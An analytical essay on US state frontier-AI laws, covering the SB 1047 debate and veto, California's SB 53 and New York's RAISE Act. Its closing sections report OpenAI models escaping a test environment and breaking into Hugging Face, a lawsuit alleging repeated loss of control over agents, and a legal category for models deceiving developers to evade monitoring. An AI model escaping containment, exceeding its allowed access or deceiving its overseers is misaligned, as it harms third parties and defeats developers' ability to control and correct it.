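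The best reply came from Anthropic, which did not yet support the bill. It agreed that a court should not blame a laptop manufacturer for a terrorist attack planned on one of its laptops, because the manufacturer cannot realistically prevent it. But it argued that a developer can train a model to refuse to help, and so should investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable measures against it. Criminal law is also a poor deterrent for a terrorist who expects to die. The bill's final text required reasonable care, which is much less than complete control.

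OpenAI (2024) objected that the federal government should handle frontier models, because they affect national security, while states should write "targeted AI policies" on problems such as biased hiring and deepfakes. Such policies are also a form of targeted restraint, but they target particular uses of AI. Wiener replied that the company had not criticised a single provision of the bill (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). Anthropic also thought federal rules might be best in theory, but doubted that Congress would act in time.

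Google warned that California would become "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment", according to LAist. Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, replied that leaving the state would not help, because the duties applied to anyone doing business there. The final text did not contain this doing-business condition, and Andreessen Horowitz had criticised the same omission in an earlier draft. A court would probably have required some connection to California, but a company could hardly have escaped the law just by moving its head office to Texas.

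### Start-ups and open models

The bill's cost threshold was $100 million of computing to train a single model. Andreessen Horowitz argued that this would catch start-ups, since many had raised more than that, but a start-up that can spend $100 million on one training run can also afford to test the result. The firm's argument about growth was stronger. Training compute was increasing about fourfold a year, and the firm pointed to the supercomputer export controls of the 1990s, whose limits would now cover smartphones. The cost threshold partly met this objection, because models would no longer be covered once they became cheap enough to train.

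Meta, which let others download its models, complained of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" and a lack of benchmarks for the safety tests, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued in *Fortune* that the bill would harm open-source development and academic research, which depends on models released by companies. Representative Zoe Lofgren, in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), feared that "kill switches" would scare off entrepreneurs who built products on these models.

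Wiener pointed out that the shutdown duty ended once a model left the developer's possession. That settles the kill switch question, but open developers had a more serious problem, because before release they would have had to consider that users might strip out the safeguards. A company whose model could help to make a pathogen might well have been unable to publish the weights. If the danger is real, the law should prevent publication. For an open model without such abilities, the main burdens would have been tests, paperwork and audits.

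Lofgren also objected that the bill concentrated on hypothetical catastrophes and neglected discrimination, misinformation and deepfakes. Wiener replied that California normally legislates on one problem at a time, and listed nine other AI bills on subjects such as election deepfakes and automated decisions. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) argued that if the risks were science fiction, companies should not mind being accountable for them. This argument is slightly too simple, because companies would have had to pay for audits and lawyers even if the risks were fictional.

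The four professors called the bill the "bare minimum". More than 120 employees of frontier AI companies also supported it, according to the forum post *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*. After the August amendments, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh" its costs, but said it was not certain of this.

People who had asked for a general pause also supported the bill. Stuart Russell, one of the four professors, had signed the 2023 letter. So had Elon Musk, who backed the bill in August 2024 (Hetzner, 2024, *Elon Musk backs California's AI safety bill, citing risk to the public*). The Future of Life Institute supported the March version but wanted it to cover more, and asked Wiener to drop the $500 million damage threshold because a tester who finds that a model can attack a power grid cannot easily tell how much damage the attack would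 do. Wiener kept the threshold. After the veto, Aguirre accused the companies of wanting to be "accountable to no one" (2024, *Statement on the veto of California bill SB 1047*).

### Newsom's veto

Newsom (2024) accepted much of the supporters' case. He wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting and that a California-only law might be justified. But he thought the bill covered both too little and too much.

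Newsom thought the bill covered too little, because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the expensive ones and the public would gain a false sense of security. He was right that the text left out such models. A biological model trained with 10^24 operations would have cost about $1 million at the price assumed earlier, too little for the agency to bring it under the law even by lowering the compute threshold. Only the whistleblower rules covered models outside the definition, protecting employees who reported that any AI model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

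However, this is a reason to add a second rule for specialised models. The veto left small models as unregulated as before and spared large ones from the bill's requirements. Weeks earlier, Wiener had defended the focus on the largest models, arguing that they had the greatest potential for both benefit and harm. Newsom later signed SB 53, which also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations.

Newsom also objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system. France, Germany and Italy had argued something close to this in Europe. The bill's duties did not depend on how a model was used, but they concerned only critical harm and fell on the developer. A bakery that used a covered model to answer questions about its opening hours would have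 had no duties under the bill, and the developer would not have had to test the model again for that use. A high-risk setting also does not help to identify the danger that worried Wiener, since a person who wants to make a pathogen can ask an ordinary chatbot. Other bills addressed uses that do depend on the setting, and Newsom noted that he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the previous 30 days.

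In his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Scott Wiener mocked Newsom's veto message for finding that the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". The two objections are compatible, because a badly chosen threshold can catch harmless models and miss dangerous ones. The California Chamber of Commerce had raised both objections in the spring. But meeting the first would have meant covering cheaper models, and with them many of the small developers whom other opponents wanted to protect.

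Newsom also wanted a law based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. Wiener called the suggestion that the bill lacked evidence "patently absurd". He had earlier told the Senate committee that he chose 10^26 because no existing model had reached it, and that without tests nobody could rule out dangerous abilities in the next generation. Grok-3 crossed that threshold about five months after the veto.

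## California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act: disclosure by the largest developers

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked a group of experts how California should regulate frontier models. Their report shaped a much milder bill, SB 53, which he signed on 29 September 2025. New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill that June, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, but Governor Kathy Hochul insisted on replacing most of it with California's text. Both laws require the largest developers to publish and follow a plan for handling catastrophic risks, but neither forbids a company from releasing a model that its own tests show to be dangerous.

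### What the experts said about thresholds

Fei-Fei Li, who had argued against SB 1047, led the group with Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the new bill, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), quotes the group's June 2025 report at length. The group wanted legislators to focus on marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what people could already do with older tools such as search engines.

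They thought no single threshold would be adequate. They pointed to the EU's mix of a compute threshold with other criteria, such as the number of users, which measures impact. A model used in 10,000 companies' products can do widespread damage even if it took little compute to train, but nobody can count its users before its release.

The experts were more sceptical of thresholds based on the developer, which they called "generally undesirable". Small companies can build influential and risky models, they said, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek. A size test can also catch a huge company in another industry that is only experimenting with AI. Whatever thresholds legislators chose, the experts wanted someone to be able to change both the numbers and the type of measure.

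SB 53 has a developer threshold, but it applies only to companies that have also passed the compute threshold. A supermarket chain with billions in revenue therefore has no duties unless it trains a very large model. Combining the thresholds does not address the worry about small companies with dangerous models.

### What SB 53 requires

The California legislature wrote in its findings that "targeted interventions" should "balance the technology's benefits and the potential for material risks" (AGORA's archived copy of the act, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Legislators also wanted to spare smaller companies behind the frontier, but conceded that these companies might one day build models that pose catastrophic risks and that California might then need another law.

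SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. If a company uses 8 × 10^25 operations in the first training run and 3 × 10^25 more to improve the model's reasoning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the law applies. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 sets no minimum training cost, so a model this large stays covered when computing gets cheaper.

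Anyone who trains such a model is a frontier developer. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Revenue is an odd measure of a developer's resources, because a new company that raises $2 billion from investors, spends it all on training and sells nothing is not a large frontier developer.

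Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. The definition would cover a model that stole $1.5 billion from a bank on its own, but not ten thousand separate frauds by ten thousand users, even if the victims lost more in total.

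A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework. In it, the company explains how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it uses outside testers, how it protects unreleased weights and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. The act does not set a standard for any of this. For example, a company that promises in its framework to have outside biologists test every new model breaks the law if it skips the test, but a company that never made the promise can release its model without the test.

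SB 53 also lets a company weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development near certain danger points, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

Under SB 53, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. For smaller developers, the report covers little more than the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and how third parties were involved in them. In addition, they must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, normally every three months. SB 53 addresses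 internal use more clearly than the EU AI Act, which may not apply to a model before release.

All frontier developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the same office, and 24 hours to alert the authorities if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
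- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour do not count.

The act also protects employees responsible for safety risks if they report a serious danger or a violation.

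The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. For the smallest companies in the upper tier, with revenue just above $500 million, that is about 0.2% of annual revenue. The penalty section does not mention smaller frontier developers, so this law sets no fines for them if they ignore their duties.

Although Newsom had criticised SB 1047 for leaving out small models, SB 53 keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and adds a revenue test, so a small biological model is still not covered. The biggest change is that SB 53 does not require reasonable care, a shutdown switch or safe release. This suggests that the burden on developers mattered more to Newsom than the gap in coverage.

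### What the bill lost, and who supported it

Scott Wiener's SB 53 was stronger when the Assembly privacy committee first approved it, by 10 votes to 0. The committee recorded that by September 2025 he had narrowed it to satisfy opponents. He removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030, although the governor's experts had stressed outside evaluation. He raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. He also removed whistleblower protection for contractors, including outside testers who report dangers.

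The Attorney General also lost the power to redefine which developers the law covers. Instead, the Department of Technology will send the legislature recommended changes every year from 2027. The experts had wanted a mechanism that could keep up with the technology, but this one requires legislators to pass a new bill for each change.

Anthropic supported SB 53 and contrasted its disclosure duties with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. It also argued that without a law, competition could tempt laboratories to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. This is a good argument, because a company that publishes bad news about its model can lose customers to one that doesn't. But Anthropic noted that it and several rivals already did most of what the bill required, so supporting it meant few changes for them.

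The committee's lists of supporters and opponents include neither OpenAI nor Meta. Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill, and its supporters included unions, children's groups and the Future of Life Institute. The institute had asked for a pause in 2023, but the bill it now supported would not delay any model.

The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association said they would oppose it unless Wiener amended it further. The three quoted what the governor's experts said about DeepSeek and argued that coverage should depend on a model's risk, not its developer's size. They were right that the revenue test could leave out small developers with dangerous models, but dropping it would have put the full set of duties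 on small companies and still missed any dangerous model trained with less than 10^26 operations.

The same groups called a $1 million fine for a paperwork error excessive and wanted companies to have 60 days to correct violations. The act ties the penalty to the severity of the violation, so a paperwork error should draw a fine far below the maximum. Their concern about the confidential reports on internal use is more serious. Those reports are exempt from California's public records law, but a hostile government would still want to steal them.

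### New York's bill as passed

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was much closer to SB 1047. The text in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) required large developers to put appropriate safeguards in place before deploying a frontier model, and prohibited deployment if it "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, through a weapon of mass destruction or a model committing a serious crime without meaningful human intervention. A developer was responsible for someone else's misuse of the model only if the misuse was foreseeable, the developer could reasonably have prevented it, and the developer's own conduct was a substantial factor.

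The definition of deployment included a company's own use of a model, except for training, testing and legal compliance, so the company could not have avoided the ban by keeping a dangerous model for its own staff.

The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing to train. It also covered smaller models distilled from them if the distillation cost more than $5 million. At $1 per 10^18 operations, $5 million buys 5 × 10^24 operations, a twentieth of the main threshold. Including distilled models was a sensible answer to a known weakness of compute thresholds, which can miss capable models trained with less compute.

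The bill defined large developers as those that had spent over $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models. Unlike a revenue threshold, this would have covered a well-funded lab with no products. The Attorney General could have sought fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, or asked a court to stop a deployment.

Some summaries of the final law mention that outside audits and employee protections were dropped. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) correctly places these provisions in earlier drafts. The text passed in June, print 6453-B, contains neither, so legislators had removed them before the bill reached the governor.

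### Hochul's rewrite

According to MultiState, Governor Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill unless she could replace its whole text with California's. Andrews reported in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, wanted stronger rules, while the technology industry pressed for weaker ones. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes a stalemate in which Hochul treated her rewrite as her best offer. Legislative leaders then got her to strengthen it.

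Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, on condition that the legislature amend it in the new year. In her signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill passed in June would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She had a point, because a developer could not know in advance what a court would consider an unreasonable risk. The legislature could have met this objection by listing required tests or safeguards, but it instead dropped the ban on deploying models that posed such a risk.

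Hochul signed the amendment, Senate Bill 8828, on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). The Assembly version, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals all of the June text. It takes its definitions, framework and transparency reports almost word for word from SB 53. It drops the ban on dangerous deployment, the rule for distilled models and the Attorney General's power to seek court orders.

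| Subject | SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered models | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million, plus some distilled models | Over 10^26 operations |
| Who has the main duties | Developers with revenue over $500 million | Developers that spent over $100 million on training compute | Developers with revenue over $500 million |
| Ban on dangerous deployment | No | Yes | No |
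| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The sponsors kept the 72-hour deadline. They also gained an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which has no equivalent in California. The office can write rules to implement the law and may add reporting requirements.

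From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement that names its main owners and contact people. The company must renew the statement every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. The requirement resembles a licence, but the office does not judge whether the model is safe. A company that fails to file risks a penalty of $1,000 a day on top of the fees it owes, and the resulting $365,000 a year is trivial for a large frontier developer.

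Suppose a company finds that its new model can guide a novice through making a nerve agent. Under the RAISE Act's June text, it could not have deployed the model until it had reduced the risk. Under the final version of either law, it must follow its own framework and publish a summary of the finding when it releases the model. If the framework permits the release, these laws do not prevent it. The company might still hold the model back because publishing such a result would be embarrassing, and disclosure laws rely heavily on that deterrent.

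### SB 53 in use

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The next month, a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had violated it by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI disputed the allegation (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The group could not itself sue for a penalty under the law.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, yet KQED concluded that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report it. This is probably right for the three kinds of incident that involve harm, since the published accounts describe intrusion and access to data, not deaths, injuries or damage near $1 billion.

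It is less clear whether the escape fits the fourth kind, deception of the developer. The law excludes only tests designed to provoke this deception. KQED reported that it expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. The state could argue that the escape subverted OpenAI's controls and showed an increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI could answer that breaking through a barrier is not the same as deceiving the people who built it.

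The June version of New York's bill would have fitted the break-in much better. Its definition covered a critical failure of technical controls, or a model acting autonomously without a user's request, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Hochul's amendment replaced that definition with California's, so New York will have the same problem in 2027. Wiener told KQED that he still considers SB 53 strong but doesn't think the work is finished.

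California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on 16 November 2026. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, not SB 53. Some allegations are close to SB 53's subject matter. Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and of breaking its own internal policies. He also says the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory faces the problem, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

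The older laws are attractive to Bonta because they let him ask a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, while SB 53 provides only for penalties against developers. SB 53's fines are larger, however. Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant under the Unfair Competition Law, so 400 violations would equal one maximum fine under SB 53.

Four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same law that month. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent further harm and "must be stopped". This is much closer to a demand for broad restraint than anything in SB 53, and the suit relies on a general law about business practices.

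### Audits and federal override

Unlike California and New York, Illinois requires outside audits of frontier developers. An auditor can check whether a company follows its framework, which is hard to judge from the company's own reports.

The federal government poses the greatest threat to all these laws. A week before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Trump issued an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). Hochul wrote on X that the federal government "doesn’t care about protecting you from the harms of AI", as Route Fifty reported. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, but Congress can pass a law that overrides it. Congress had not passed such a law for frontier models by the end of March 2026, when Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) described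 the states as leading in the absence of federal legislation.

If the federal government adopts incident reporting rules at least as strict as those of California and New York, each state can let developers follow the federal rules instead, though New York would still require copies of the reports. SB 53 also does not apply where federal law overrides it. If Congress overrode the state laws without imposing its own duties, developers could again decide for themselves what to disclose.
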